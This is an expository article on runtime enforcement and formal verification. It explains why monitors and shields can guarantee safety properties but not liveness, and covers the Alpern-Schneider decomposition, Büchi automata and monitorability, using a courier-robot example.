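# Why runtime enforcement can guarantee safety properties but not liveness

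## What does a runtime monitor see, and what does it mean to enforce a property?

Runtime enforcement makes a system obey a rule while it runs. A separate component stands between the system and its surroundings, reads each action the system is about to take, and lets the action through, blocks it or substitutes another. Firewalls and operating systems work this way, as Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) note in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. Machine learning researchers have adapted the idea, which they call shielding, to agents that learn by trial and error.

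Theorists have proved that, under natural conditions, an enforcer can guarantee that something bad never happens but not that something good eventually happens. This is because no finite stretch of behaviour shows that the good thing will never come. How far this limit applies in a given case depends on what the enforcer reads and what it may change.

### Traces, prefixes and properties

A trace is the sequence of states or actions that a system produces over a whole run. In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider write it as s₀s₁s₂…, where a single indivisible action leads from each state to the next. Ligatti and colleagues list the actions instead of the states, and describe how to convert between the two forms. A prefix is a finite initial part of a trace. At any moment during a run, an observer has seen only a prefix.

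Theorists usually treat traces as infinite because a server or an operating system has no natural last step. Leslie Lamport, who introduced much of this vocabulary, defends the idealisation in his online tutorial *Session 9 Liveness*. He grants that nothing runs for ever, but compares infinite traces to the infinite set of integers, which is a convenient abstraction even though nobody could write all of them down. Alpern and Schneider represent a run that finishes by repeating its final state for ever, so a program that halts after ten steps still has an infinite trace.

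A property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property when every trace it can produce belongs to the set. This definition excludes requirements that compare runs with one another. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that the cryptographic keys from all of a program's runs must form a uniform distribution. No single run satisfies or violates that rule, so a monitor that observes only single runs cannot enforce it.

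### The courier robot

A courier robot, for example, can take three kinds of step. In a step w, it moves along a clear corridor or waits, both of which are harmless. In a step h, it enters a hazard, such as a flooded passage that would ruin the parcel. In a step d, it delivers the parcel. A courier that has stopped for good counts as waiting, so its trace ends in w w w …. This is the convention about finished runs, expressed in terms of actions.

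Property P has two clauses. The hazard clause requires that no h occurs before the first d, and the delivery clause requires that d eventually occurs. Four traces show how the clauses combine.

| Trace | No h before the first d | d happens | Belongs to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| w w d, then w for ever | yes | yes | yes |
| w w d h, then w for ever | yes | yes | yes |
| w h w d, then w for ever | no | yes | no |
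| w for ever | yes | no | no |

The h in the second row does no damage to P, because an empty-handed robot may drive through the water as it likes.

Suppose the courier has taken a million steps, all of them w. P forbids none of these steps, but they do not guarantee that the trace will belong to P. If the next step is d, the trace will belong to P whatever follows. If the next step is h, or if w continues forever, it will not. The record of the first million steps is the same in all three cases.

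### "Always" and "eventually"

One clause of P is a safety property and the other is a liveness property, terms that come from Lamport (1977). In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, he described a safety property as one which states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property as one which states that "something must happen". Lamport (1980), *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, added the words "bad" and "good", so that safety properties assert that "something bad never happens" and liveness properties that "something good must eventually happen". His stock example of a safety property is that a program never halts with the wrong answer, and his stock example of a liveness property is that it does halt. Exact definitions in terms of prefixes followed in the mid-1980s.

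The 1980 paper uses temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things stand over time, which Amir Pnueli had brought into computer science in 1977. Two operators do most of the work:

- □A, read "always A", holds at a point in a trace when A is true at that point and at every later one.
- ◇A, read "eventually A", holds when A is true at that point or at some later one.

The operators can be combined as □◇A, "always eventually A", which means that at every point A is true now or will be true later, and hence that A is true infinitely often. For the courier, ◇d is the delivery clause, while □◇d would require infinitely many deliveries. A courier that makes ten thousand deliveries and then no more satisfies ◇d but not □◇d.

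The formula □¬h, "never a hazard", is stronger than the hazard clause because it also rules out the harmless drive home through the water. Expressing P takes another operator, "until". P is (¬h) U d, read "not h until d", which also requires that d eventually happens. Requirements of this form are common. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) gives an example in which a program must do nothing bad before it has called its initialisation function.

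Lamport's title refers to a choice between two views of time. In the first, "eventually" is a claim about every possible future of the system, and "not never" is weaker because the thing has to happen in only one of those futures. In the second, both are claims about the single future that will actually occur, so they are equivalent. Monitoring fits the second view because a monitor follows one run.

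### Monitors, enforcers and shields

Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". In runtime verification, their subject, the monitor detects when a run has met or broken a property but typically does not change the run. They contrast this with model checking, which examines all possible runs of a system and needs a complete model to do so. A monitor needs no such model, so engineers can attach one to software whose inner workings they do not know.

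The drawback is that a monitor observes only one run, up to the present moment, and usually only a few of its variables. Leucker and Schallhart point out that a repeated reading therefore doesn't show that the system is in a loop, because something outside the record may have changed. For example, a courier that passes the same door for the third time may be lost, or it may be waiting for a lift.

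An enforcer can also change what the run does. Ligatti and colleagues therefore distinguish the input trace, which is the sequence of actions the system attempts, from the output trace, which is the sequence that reaches the outside world. A monitor can check a log file the next morning, but an enforcer has to decide after the robot has signalled h and before it moves. The simplest enforcers can only stop the system, while others can drop single actions or add their own. Security researchers often call enforcers "monitors" too, so a theorem about what "program monitors" can enforce is about enforcers.

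A shield is an enforcer around a learning agent. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, collects rewards and gradually settles on the behaviour that earns the most reward. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the agent has to try actions to learn what they do, and some of them may be harmful. Their example is a delivery drone, similar to the courier robot. The shield either checks each action the drone picks and replaces the unsafe ones, or gives the drone a list of safe actions to pick from.

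Neither arrangement requires knowledge of how the agent learns. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) depends only on the behaviour it monitors, the specification, and a simplified description of the environment. A plain monitor doesn't need the environment description, but a shield uses it to work out in advance which actions lead to a violation, so its guarantees hold only as far as that description is accurate.

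### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti and colleagues, building on earlier authors, use two conditions to say when an enforcer does its job. An enforcer is sound if whatever it lets through satisfies the property. It is transparent if it leaves unchanged every run that already satisfies the property. Put together, the conditions require that for every input trace σ the enforcer produce an output trace τ such that

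1. τ belongs to the property, and
2. if σ already belonged to the property, then τ = σ.

Ligatti and colleagues also define a looser version, in which σ and τ need only be equivalent by some standard suited to the system. Two equivalent runs must be either both valid or both invalid under every property.

Soundness and transparency are each easy to meet alone. An enforcer that blocks nothing is transparent for any property, because every valid run passes unchanged, but soundness fails the first time the courier takes a parcel into the water. If the enforcer blocks everything, the courier stays where it is and its trace is w forever. The hazard clause holds because no h ever occurs, but transparency fails, since the blocked courier may have been about to deliver by a dry route. Lamport's tutorial has a similar example from programming, the rule that no two processes may be in their critical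 sections (stretches of code that only one process may execute at a time) at once. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section satisfies that rule trivially.

But blocking everything is sound only if the property allows the robot to stay still. P does not, because a courier that never moves violates the delivery clause. To be trivially sound for P, an enforcer would have to ignore the robot and deliver the parcel itself, which it cannot do if it can only block actions.

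An enforcer can easily meet both conditions for the hazard clause alone. It passes every w and d, and every h that follows a delivery, but stops the robot for good at the first attempted h before any delivery. If the courier attempts w w d h, the enforcer changes nothing. If it attempts w w h w d, the output is w w followed by waiting forever, which satisfies the hazard clause.

Transparency does not require the enforcer to let this second courier deliver its parcel, even though the courier would have done so if the enforcer had refused only the one bad turn. The condition applies only to runs that are valid from beginning to end, and the attempted run had already violated the property. For invalid runs, the enforcer may do anything that produces a valid output, so permanently stopping a robot after a single wrong turn counts as correct enforcement.

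Work on shields tends to be stricter here. Könighofer and colleagues require that a shield not hinder safe actions, and *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as minimally interfering when they intervene if and only if the run would otherwise certainly violate the specification. Under such a rule, a courier that has tried one flooded passage can still use the dry ones.

### "Safety" as a technical word

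In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) explains safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. Neither explanation involves harm, so the word "safety" can be misleading. He recalls taking both terms from Petri nets, a formalism for describing concurrent systems, where they have other meanings.

Many safety properties in this sense have nothing to do with danger. Alpern and Schneider include "first come, first served", where the bad thing is serving a request while an earlier one still waits. Some requirements that sound like progress are also safety properties. Lamport notes in his tutorial that finishing within a billion years is one, since a record of the first billion years is enough to show that it has failed.

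Conversely, serious harm can occur without violating any safety property. If the courier robot is carrying an antidote to a poisoned patient and waits forever in a dry corridor, the patient dies, but the robot never violates the hazard clause. It violates the delivery clause, which is a liveness property like Alpern and Schneider's "guaranteed service", under which every request is eventually met. In everyday speech, we would reasonably call that robot unsafe.

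Research on learning agents also uses "safety" in this technical sense. Könighofer and colleagues write that shields typically enforce safety properties, and one of their examples is that a drone must reach its target within 30 minutes. A requirement that the drone reach its target eventually, with no deadline, would not be a safety property.

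## Why does every property split into a safety part and a liveness part?

Proofs about "something bad" and "something good" need exact definitions of both phrases, which Alpern and Schneider gave in 1985. They also showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The courier's rule P is therefore typical in combining a hazard clause with a delivery clause.

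### The definitions in symbols

Let σ and β be infinite traces and α a finite sequence of steps. Let σᵢ be the first i steps of σ, and σᵢβ those steps followed by β.

- **Safety.** P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a prefix that no continuation can repair: ∀σ: σ ∉ P ⇒ (∃i ≥ 0: ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P).
- **Liveness.** P is a liveness property if every finite sequence has some continuation that lands in P: ∀α: ∃β: αβ ∈ P.

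A bad prefix of a property P is a finite sequence with no continuation in P. P is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, and a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes.

A safety property requires that some bad thing never happen, so once it has happened, no later event can make up for it. The definition's only other restriction is that the bad thing must happen at an identifiable point in the trace.

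The liveness definition needs more justification. Suppose someone proposes a pure "good thing" property that has a bad prefix α. Then α is itself a bad thing that the property forbids, so the property is at least partly a safety property. Alpern and Schneider conclude that no definition of liveness can be more permissive than theirs.

Alpern and Schneider considered whether a narrower definition of liveness might be better, and tried two. "Absolute liveness" requires that a trace in the property stay in it whatever finite sequence one puts in front. This excludes guaranteed service, because a trace with no requests and no answers satisfies it but violates it once a single request is put in front. "Uniform liveness" requires one ending that works after every finite sequence. This excludes the property "if A holds at the start, then from some point on B always holds; otherwise, from some point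 on B never holds", because the right ending depends on the start. Alpern and Schneider think both of these excluded properties ought to count as liveness, so they kept the wide definition. They grant that nobody can prove such a definition correct, since "good thing" is not a well-defined concept.

### Six familiar requirements

| Requirement | Does it have bad prefixes? | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion: two processes are never in their critical sections at once | Yes, and every violation has one: the run up to the moment when both are inside | Safety |
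| Partial correctness: a program that starts from a proper input never halts with a wrong answer | Yes, and every violation has one: the run up to the wrong halt | Safety |
| Termination: the program eventually halts | No, since a running program may still halt | Liveness |
| Starvation freedom: a process makes progress infinitely often | No, since steady progress may begin at any time | Liveness |
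| Request-response: every request eventually gets an answer | No, since the answer may still come | Liveness |
| "p until q": q eventually happens, and p holds at every step before it | Yes, if p fails before q happens; but a trace where p holds for ever and q never comes has none | Neither |

In starvation freedom, the good thing is an infinite collection of events. A bad thing can always be identified at a single point, so the two notions are not symmetric.

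*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) explains why no finite record can show whether a run satisfies the request-response rule. Any finite record can be followed by endless acknowledgements, which satisfies the rule, or by endless requests with no acknowledgement, which breaks it.

*Recognizing safety and liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987) reports that Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck classed "p until q" as a liveness property in 1985. Alpern and Schneider do not, because p failing before q holds is a bad thing.

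### Distance between traces

The 1985 proof uses topology, the study of notions such as nearness and limits. The computer scientist Gordon Plotkin came up with the idea of describing safety and liveness this way.

Amjad and colleagues define the distance between two different traces as 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of opening steps on which they agree. Traces that differ at their first step are at distance 1, and traces that agree for exactly ten steps are at distance 1/1024. If a courier waits n steps and then delivers, its trace is at distance 2⁻ⁿ from the trace of a courier that waits forever, so the later the delivery, the closer the trace is to one with no delivery.

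A *basic open set* contains all the traces that begin with a given prefix, such as w w d. An *open set* is any union of basic open sets. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains open sets in terms of an observer who sees each state as the system produces it. The observer may declare that a property holds only when every possible continuation would satisfy it. The open sets are the properties that this observer can confirm in finite time whenever they hold. "Eventually d" is open, because the observer can confirm it as soon as d occurs.

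A *closed set* is the complement of an open set, so any trace outside a closed set belongs to some basic open set that is entirely outside the closed set. This means the trace has a bad prefix, one whose every continuation is also outside. The closed sets are therefore exactly the safety properties.

A *dense set* shares at least one trace with every non-empty open set, much as every interval on the number line contains a fraction. Every non-empty open set contains a basic one, so it is enough to check the basic ones. A set is therefore dense if, for every finite α, it contains a trace that begins with α, and this is the definition of liveness.

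The proof also needs the safety closure of P, written cl(P), which is the smallest safety property that contains P. It always exists because safety properties are closed sets, so the intersection of all those containing P is also closed. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) describes cl(P) directly as containing each trace whose prefixes are all prefixes of traces in P. The closure therefore adds to P exactly the violating traces that have no bad prefix.

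### The proof

**Theorem (Alpern and Schneider, 1985).** Every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

The safety part is cl(P). The liveness part, L, contains every trace except those that lie in cl(P) but outside P:

L = ¬(cl(P) − P) = P ∪ ¬cl(P)

Here ¬ means the complement of a set, or all traces outside it. The two expressions agree because a trace not covered by the exception is either in P or outside the closure.

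1. *The intersection of the two parts is P.* Distribute the intersection over the union:

   cl(P) ∩ L = cl(P) ∩ (P ∪ ¬cl(P))
   = (cl(P) ∩ P) ∪ (cl(P) ∩ ¬cl(P))
   = P ∪ ∅
   = P

The set cl(P) ∩ P equals P because the closure contains P. The set cl(P) ∩ ¬cl(P) is empty because no trace is both inside and outside the closure.

2. *cl(P) is a safety property.* This holds by the definition of the closure.

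3. *L is a liveness property.* Suppose it is not. Then L is not dense, so some non-empty open set O has no trace in common with L, and O must lie inside cl(P) − P. Now remove O from cl(P). The remainder still contains all of P, since O contained none of it. The remainder is also closed, because it is the intersection of cl(P) with the complement of O, and both are closed. It is therefore a safety property that contains P and is smaller than cl(P). But cl(P) is the smallest such property, which is a contradiction.

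Step 3 can also be proved without topology, by showing that every finite sequence α has a continuation in L. If some continuation of α lies in P, it also lies in L, because L contains P. If none does, then α is not a prefix of any trace in P, so every continuation of α lies outside the safety part, cl(P). L contains every trace outside cl(P), so it contains these continuations.

Amjad and colleagues proved the same result another way. They first showed that every property is the union of one that a finite prefix can always confirm and one that a finite prefix can never confirm, then took complements to get the safety and liveness parts. They also checked their proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each logical step.

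### The courier's rule, decomposed

The closure of the courier's P, which is (¬h) U d, contains every trace whose finite prefixes are all prefixes of traces in P. A sequence of w's is a prefix of a trace in P, since a delivery may follow. So is any sequence in which d comes before any h, but not one in which h comes first. The closure therefore consists of the traces with no h before the first d, which is the hazard clause. It includes the trace in which the courier waits forever, because each prefix of that trace contains only w's.

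The trace w w w … is the only one in the closure but outside P. If a trace obeys the hazard clause and never contains d, it cannot contain h either, so every step is w. The liveness part L is therefore every trace except w w w …. L is a liveness property because adding a single d to any finite sequence avoids the excluded trace.

| Trace | In cl(P): no h before the first d | In L: any trace but w for ever | In P | Satisfies ◇d |
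|---|---|---|---|---|
| w w d, then w for ever | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| w h w d, then w for ever | no | yes | no | yes |
| h, then w for ever | no | yes | no | no |
| w for ever | yes | no | no | no |

The last column holds the delivery clause, "eventually d", which also works as the liveness part and is the one most people would have named. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, a set of lecture slides, splits "p until q" into "eventually q" and a safety property called "p weak-until q", which requires p to hold until q happens, or forever if q never happens. If p is "no hazard" and q is "delivery", the weak-until property is the hazard clause.

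So the split is not unique. L is looser than the delivery clause, since it accepts a courier that drives straight into the water and waits there forever, but the hazard clause already rules out that trace. Manolios and Trefler proved that cl(P) is the strongest safety property that can appear in any decomposition of P, and that L is the weakest property that can be paired with it. They see this as useful in practice because safety properties are often easier to check automatically than liveness properties. A tool that checks cl(P) rules out as many traces as any safety check for P can, and for the courier it leaves only one more to rule out.

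### Computing the two parts

Alpern and Schneider's 1987 paper turns the theorem into a procedure for properties that a Büchi automaton can describe. A Büchi automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads an infinite trace one step at a time, moving between states along labelled arrows. Some states are marked as accepting, and the automaton accepts a trace if it visits those states infinitely often. It rejects a trace if it meets a step for which its current state has no arrow, or if from some point on it never visits an accepting state again. A missing arrow corresponds to a bad thing, and a return to accepting states corresponds to a good thing.

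An automaton m for the courier needs two states. It starts in Carrying, where w leads back to Carrying, d leads to Delivered, and h has no arrow. In Delivered, every step leads back to Delivered. Only Delivered is accepting.

The safety part, Safe(m), is the automaton m with every state made accepting. It can reject a trace only through a missing arrow, so every rejection happens at a definite point. The liveness part, Live(m), keeps m's original accepting states and adds an accepting state called Trap, which the automaton never leaves once it enters. Every missing arrow in m goes to Trap in Live(m), so no finite sequence can make Live(m) reject.

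| | m | Safe(m) | Live(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting states | Delivered | Carrying, Delivered | Delivered, Trap |
| Step h while in Carrying | no arrow | no arrow | leads to Trap |
| Traces it accepts | P | no h before the first d | every trace but w for ever |

These are the two parts worked out by hand above. The construction works only if every state that cannot reach an accepting state is deleted first. For example, the automaton for P could reasonably have included a third state, Ruined, which is entered on h and never left. That automaton would still describe P, but making all three of its states accepting would allow every hazard.

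The Trap construction works for deterministic automata, in which each state has at most one arrow for each step. Some properties, such as "from some point on, p always holds", have no deterministic Büchi automaton. For these, Alpern and Schneider run m side by side with another automaton that accepts exactly the traces outside the closure, and accept a trace if either automaton does.

One example is total correctness, which requires a program started from a proper input to halt with the right answer. It splits into partial correctness, a safety property, and termination, a liveness property. Programmers already treated the two separately.

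We can also use the construction to test whether an automaton describes a safety or a liveness property. Once its useless states are removed, an automaton describes a safety property if and only if making all its remaining states accepting adds no new traces. It describes a liveness property if and only if it accepts every trace after that change.

The distinction between safety and liveness grew out of how each is proved, and the 1987 paper explains the connection for deterministic automata. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the courier, the invariant could be "the parcel is delivered or the robot has stayed on dry floor". A liveness proof also needs a measure of remaining work, a whole number that every step reduces until the good thing happens. The number of corridor segments left works for a courier that always moves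 forward, but not for one that may wait, because waiting leaves the number unchanged.

### What the labels do not mean

A companion theorem in the 1985 paper shows that if a system has more than one possible state, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties. Safety and liveness are therefore not entirely separate, since a list of liveness requirements can together impose a safety property.

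The proof is short. Pick two different states a and b. Let Lₐ be the set of traces that end in a repeated for ever, and L_b the set that end in b repeated for ever. Both are liveness properties, since one can attach either ending to any finite sequence, and they have no trace in common. Then

(P ∪ Lₐ) ∩ (P ∪ L_b) = P ∪ (Lₐ ∩ L_b) = P

and both sets on the left are liveness properties, because adding traces to a dense set leaves it dense.

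The hazard clause, although a pure safety property, is the intersection of two liveness properties, "obey the hazard clause or end in w for ever" and "obey the hazard clause or end in d for ever". No finite record can break either one. A courier that drives into the water can still satisfy either requirement, but not both, since no trace ends in both ways. A list of requirements can therefore prohibit something even if each item on it is a liveness property. Plotkin disliked the 1985 definition for a related reason, that the intersection of two liveness properties need not be a liveness property.

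This companion theorem depends on treating every run as infinite. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018), a paper on secure compilation, uses a model in which finished runs stay finite and a class called dense properties takes the place of liveness. In that model, every property is still the intersection of a safety property and a dense property, but a property that excludes some finished run is never the intersection of two dense properties.

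Only the trivial property that allows every trace is both a safety property and a liveness property. A safety property equals its closure, and the closure of a liveness property is the set of all traces, so a property that is both must contain every trace. A nontrivial liveness requirement therefore has no equivalent safety requirement. Adding a deadline to it creates a different property, which accepts fewer traces.

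### Requirements that need their own version

The theorem covers only properties that can be checked one trace at a time. Clarkson and Schneider studied security policies that don't fit this form. One is noninterference, under which commands from users with high clearance must not affect what users with low clearance see. Whether a trace is acceptable depends on whether the system could also produce a matching trace without the high-clearance commands, so the trace can't be judged alone. Similarly, a requirement that mean response time stay under one second is a property if it applies to each run separately, but not if it applies to the mean over all runs, because a very slow run is then acceptable if such runs are rare.

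Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of acceptable systems, where each system is a set of traces. The definitions of safety and liveness carry over, with a finite collection of partial runs in place of a single prefix. Every violation of a safety hyperproperty appears in some finite collection that no extension can repair. For example, a system may be required to look deterministic to a low-clearance user. Two runs that begin alike for that user and then visibly differ are enough to show a violation. A limit on mean response time over all runs is a liveness hyperproperty, because one can always add enough quick runs to bring the average down. They proved that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty.

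Their work also shows that if some fixed number k of runs is always enough to show a violation, the requirement is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running in parallel.

Removing some of a system's possible runs never causes it to violate an ordinary property, but can cause it to violate a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs don't depend on the secret. But without the options 0 and 1, it always outputs the secret. An enforcer that blocks actions also removes possible runs, so it can in principle create a leak.

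*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) extends the split to properties that assign each trace a value instead of a yes or no. Instead of intersecting the safety and liveness parts, it takes the smaller of their two values on each trace. *Probably Safe or Live* (2014) proves that the split exists for properties of trees whose branches carry probabilities.

In the branching view of time, a property concerns the tree of all the futures open to a system. Manolios and Trefler found that safety and liveness each come in two kinds here, because there are two reasonable ways to cut a tree short. One can stop every branch at some finite depth, or stop some branches and let others run on forever. Each way gives its own closure, and the closure determines the kind of safety and liveness, which they call "universal" if every branch stops and "existential" otherwise. Of the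 four ways to pair a kind of safety with a kind of liveness, three can express every property.

Only the pairing of universal safety with existential liveness fails. A counterexample is the requirement "on every branch, the parcel eventually arrives". Any tree whose branches have all stopped can still grow into one where the parcel arrives on every branch, so the only universal safety property that contains this requirement is the set of all trees. The liveness part would then have to be the requirement itself. But the requirement isn't existentially live, because if one branch already runs on for ever with the parcel undelivered, growing the other branches can't change that.

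## Can a monitor ever tell that a liveness property has been broken?

A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so a monitor can never tell from a finite record that a run has broken one. But many requirements, like the courier's P, combine a safety part with a liveness part. A monitor can detect some violations of these requirements, and the safety closure determines which ones.

### Every reported violation is a safety violation

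**Claim.** A finite sequence α is a bad prefix of P if and only if it is a bad prefix of cl(P).

1. Suppose α is bad for cl(P), so no continuation of α lies in cl(P). Since cl(P) contains P, no continuation lies in P either.
2. Suppose α is bad for P, so no trace in P begins with α. A trace belongs to cl(P) only if each of its prefixes is also a prefix of some trace in P. No trace that begins with α can meet that condition, so α is bad for cl(P).

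A monitor for P and a monitor for cl(P) can therefore raise the alarm after the same sequences. Both miss the traces that violate P but belong to cl(P). For the courier the only such trace is w w w …, so a monitor for P can report a courier that takes the parcel into the water but not one that waits forever.

### Good prefixes and inconclusive verdicts

A monitor can also confirm that a run satisfies a property P if it observes a good prefix, which is a finite sequence whose every continuation lies in P. A good prefix of P is a bad prefix of P's complement, so by the claim above, a monitor can confirm success only for traces in P that have a good prefix. Amjad and colleagues call the set of these traces the *guarantee kernel* of P. If the kernel is all of P, they call P a guarantee property, and other authors call it a co-safety property.

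The courier's P is a guarantee property. Every trace in it has a first d with no h before it, and the prefix that ends with that d is good. A monitor can therefore confirm every success of P, although it can't detect the failure in which neither d nor h ever occurs.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart built a version of linear temporal logic (LTL, the notation with □ and ◇) on these ideas. Given a finite prefix, it returns one of three verdicts:

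- true, if the prefix is good;
- false, if the prefix is bad;
- inconclusive, if it is neither.

The verdicts "true" and "false" are final. Amjad and colleagues argue that "inconclusive" is better understood as the absence of a truth value than as a third one. The infinite trace will either satisfy the property or violate it, but the prefix does not yet determine which.

We therefore can't work out the verdict on a compound formula from the verdicts on its parts. Before the courier's first step, "eventually h" and "eventually a step other than h" are both inconclusive, yet "one or the other" is already true, because any first step will satisfy one of them. "Eventually h" and "eventually d" are also both inconclusive, but "one or the other" is inconclusive too, since the courier may wait forever. Amjad and colleagues avoid the problem by assigning each formula the sets of sequences that confirm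 and refute it, and combining those sets instead of the verdicts.

*A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) describes a standard way to build such a monitor. It runs two deterministic automata side by side, one for cl(P), the closure of P, and one for the closure of P's complement. Each rejects only when it has no arrow for the next event. If the first rejects, no continuation satisfies P, so the verdict is "false". If the second rejects, no continuation violates P, so the verdict is "true". For the courier, the first automaton has no arrow for an h before delivery, so the monitor gives "false" if h comes first. The second has no arrow for a d before any hazard, so the monitor gives "true" if d comes first. The monitor stays inconclusive on w.

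### Defining "monitorable"

Running a monitor that can never reach a verdict wastes resources. Pnueli and Zaks (2006) therefore defined monitorability relative to what the monitor has already seen. A property is monitorable after a prefix u if some finite continuation v makes uv a good or a bad prefix. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011) point out in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* that if there is no such v, the operator may as well switch the monitor off.

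Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call a prefix "ugly" if no finite continuation of it is good or bad. In their definition, a property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes:

∀u ∃v: (∀β: uvβ ∈ P) or (∀β: uvβ ∉ P)

Here u and v are finite and β is infinite. This version quantifies over all prefixes, so monitorability no longer depends on the stage a run has reached. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) gives an example where the two versions differ. In the courier's terms, the property is "the first step is w, and d happens infinitely often". A verdict is possible before the run starts, because a first step of h would refute the property, but no verdict is ever possible after a first step of w.

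The definition gives different results for the following four properties, and it does not simply separate safety from liveness.

Every violation of "never h" has a bad prefix, the run ending at the first h. The property has no good prefixes, since h could always come later. For the same reason, it has no ugly prefixes, so it is monitorable. But if the courier always avoids the water, h never occurs and the verdict stays inconclusive forever.

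"Eventually d" is the reverse, because a monitor can confirm it at the first d but can never refute it. It is monitorable because any prefix could be followed by a d, which would confirm it. It is also a liveness property, so a property can be monitorable even when no monitor can detect a violation of it.

"Always eventually d" has neither good nor bad prefixes, because after any finite record, endless deliveries would satisfy it and endless waiting would violate it. Every prefix is therefore ugly. Bauer notes that the same holds for any liveness property without good prefixes. Diekert and colleagues cite a stronger result, that a property of this form is not a countable union of monitorable properties.

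"Every request is eventually served" is the request-response rule, which no finite record can confirm or refute, so all its prefixes are ugly too.

### A monitorable property with an unobservable half

The conjunction "never h, and always eventually d" combines two of these properties. An h could follow any prefix and would refute the conjunction, so the conjunction has no ugly prefixes and counts as monitorable.

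The conjunction's liveness half still adds nothing to what a monitor can report. The closure of the conjunction is "never h", because any finite sequence without h can be continued with endless deliveries. By the claim above, a monitor for the conjunction raises the alarm after exactly the same sequences as a monitor for "never h". Neither property has good prefixes, so the two monitors are identical. Both give an inconclusive verdict on a dry courier, whether it delivers every day or never.

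Diekert and colleagues point out that a property is monitorable if some finite sequence settles it by appearing anywhere in a run, however little a monitor can determine about runs without that sequence. They call such a sequence a forbidden factor. Any property therefore becomes monitorable if we add a new possible step and say that this step violates the property. They give the example of a monitor that checks a text file by waiting for a non-printable character, which would be small and correct but would miss even basic syntax errors. They conclude that this definition of monitorability is not robust and ask whether a better one exists.

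They also prove that this pattern is the only one for monitors with finitely many states. If a property has a monitor with n states, a single sequence of length at most (n − 1)² settles the property after any prefix. The construction merges "true" and "false" into one final state, which every other state can reach in at most n − 1 steps. It starts with a path from one state to the final state, finds where that path leads from the next state, adds a path from there to the final state, and continues until the sequence takes every state to the final state. For "never h" the settling sequence is h, and for "eventually d" it is d.

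Researchers disagree about whether such properties should count as monitorable. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019), Aceto, Achilleos, Francalanza and colleagues consider the property "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached". It is monitorable in Pnueli and Zaks's sense, but not under several stricter definitions that admit only safety properties. Falcone and colleagues explain that one of these, Viswanathan and Kim's, also requires that a program be able to list the bad prefixes, because a monitor has to compute its verdicts.

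Another response is to take into account what the system can do. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define monitorability relative to a model of the system and to what an observer can see of it. A property is then monitorable if, after any observation the system can produce, the observer could still see something further that settles whether the property holds. The notes prove that an algorithm can decide whether a property is monitorable when a Büchi automaton describes the system. Suppose the courier's building has no flooded passages, so that h is impossible. Then "never h, and always eventually d" is no longer monitorable, because seeing h was the only way to reach a verdict.

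A monitor can also detect a liveness violation if it has a model of the system. For example, if we know that a courier that has not delivered within a hundred steps has broken down for good, then a hundred w's show that "eventually d" has been violated. This verdict is only as reliable as the model, because the w's alone do not rule out a later delivery.

### Which properties are monitorable?

In the topology from the previous section, the *frontier* of P consists of the traces in cl(P) that are outside the guarantee kernel. These are the traces on which a monitor never reaches a verdict, so a finite prefix is ugly exactly when every trace that begins with it lies in the frontier. P is therefore monitorable exactly when no finite prefix has all its continuations in the frontier, or in topological terms, when the frontier has an empty interior. Diekert and Leucker first established this, and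 Amjad and colleagues derived it independently.

The frontier of the courier's P contains only the trace w w w …. The frontier of "always eventually d" contains every trace. The properties "never h" and "never h, and always eventually d" have the same frontier, the set of all traces without h.

*The complexity of being monitorable* (Camerlo and Dagnino, 2026) shows that a property is monitorable exactly when it is the union of an open set and a nowhere dense set. The open set contains the traces that a monitor can confirm. A set is nowhere dense if every finite sequence can be extended to one that no trace in the set begins with. The set of traces without h is nowhere dense, because any finite sequence can be extended with an h, and no trace in the set begins with the result.

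Every subset of a nowhere dense set is nowhere dense, and hence monitorable. The property "never h, and X" is therefore monitorable for any X, even one that no program could evaluate. Camerlo and Dagnino note that monitorable sets can be arbitrarily complex.

They also suggest using the size of the interior of a property's frontier to measure how far the property is from being monitorable. This interior is the set of traces that begin with an ugly prefix. For "always eventually d" it contains every trace, and for "the first step is w, and d happens infinitely often" it contains every trace that starts with w. The measure does not help with "never h, and always eventually d", whose frontier has an empty interior.

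Monitorable properties remain monitorable under complement and under finite unions and intersections, but not always under infinite intersections. For any number i, "at least i deliveries" is monitorable, since i more deliveries would confirm it. But the intersection of all these properties is "infinitely many deliveries", which is not monitorable.

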